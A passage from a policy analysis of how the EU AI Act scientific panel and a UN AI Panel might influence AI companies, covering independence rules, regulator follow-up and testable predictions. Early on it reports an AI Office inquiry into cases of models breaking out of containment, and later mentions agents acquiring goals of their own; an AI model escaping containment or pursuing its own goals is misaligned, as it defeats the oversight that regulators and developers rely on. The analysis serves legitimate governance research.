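This option has some of the best evidence behind it. Laws on terrorist financing changed when banks could act on somebody else's findings, and the design of oil tankers changed when ports could do the same.

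Evidence from the EU panel itself is starting to appear. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a news item of 25 November 2026, reports that the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. This is much better evidence of influence than two events happening close together, but it concerns only the questions. The Commission mentions no alert, and the panel seems to have joined an inquiry that was already under way.

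Bengio's membership makes it harder to trace the influence of the UN AI Panel. He co-chaired the September brief and advises the body that helped write the questions, so ideas from the brief could have reached the AI Office through him without anyone citing it. But the Commission was taking a hard line before the brief appeared. On 11 September, a spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

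The EU panel also depends on the Commission in ways that could weaken it. The Commission appoints the members and the chair, and its staff provide the secretariat. A cautious Commission could close an awkward alert. The Commission was also slow to set up the panel. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reported in 2025 that the Commission meant to rely on alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began. The Commission appointed no experts until June 2026, when two months of that year remained.

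The EU panel's independence rules are stricter than the UN panel's. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their judgement. Technology company employees who sit on the UN AI Panel would probably have to leave either the panel or their jobs under such a rule. The rule makes the EU panel more independent but excludes some people with direct knowledge of the most advanced systems. The panel also has to keep company secrets, so the public may never see some of its advice.

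Companies have the most reason to object, and the AI Act's exemption for research gives them a legal argument. The United States would be unlikely to welcome a panel that could lead to a fine for an American company.

The UN AI Panel could get some of the same benefit without new powers. A national regulator could announce that it will open a preliminary inquiry whenever a UN brief concerns a company in its territory. This would not require a UN vote, but it would give companies a strong reason to lobby the experts over the wording of each brief, so the Panel would first need clear rules on conflicts of interest.

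These options can work together. The yearly report could stay neutral, the incident briefs could include replies, and regulators could decide which briefs to follow up. Peer review is the least urgent of the four, because the countries that matter most are the least likely to cooperate.

### Predictions that could prove this wrong

If governments begin to review one another's AI policies, they should draw lots for the order, as the Human Rights Council did, so that researchers can compare reviewed countries with those still waiting. The evidence so far suggests that review would produce more promises and some new policies, but would not change what companies do in countries that cannot penalise them. The case for connecting panels to regulators would be much weaker if companies in those countries began to allow more outside testing soon after a review and companies in the waiting countries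 did not.

Such a test would need many countries. Suppose that 20% of waiting countries pass a law requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that review raises the share to 40%. With 20 countries in each group, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{20}+\frac{0.4\times0.6}{20}}\approx 0.14$$

or 14 percentage points, so even a doubling could easily be due to chance. With 80 countries in each group, the standard error would fall to 7 points and the effect would be fairly clear. A review limited to 20 countries would therefore be more practical but would teach researchers much less.

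Another prediction is that where the law does not require companies to report incidents, a company criticised in a brief will volunteer less information over the next year than similar companies. The UN AI Panel could test this by choosing at random which incidents to write about, from among those that equally deserve a brief. If the companies it wrote about then disclosed at least as much as the others, the worry that briefs discourage disclosure would be exaggerated.

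The EU inquiries allow a test without creating a new institution. The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about containment and about their safety and security practices. The UN AI Panel has put more weight on how training can give agents goals of their own. If change depends on a regulator's powers, the companies should have changed more by the end of 2027 in the areas where the AI Office demanded answers. If they have changed their training methods just as much without the AI Office pressing them on it, then a panel with no powers can achieve more than most of the evidence suggests.
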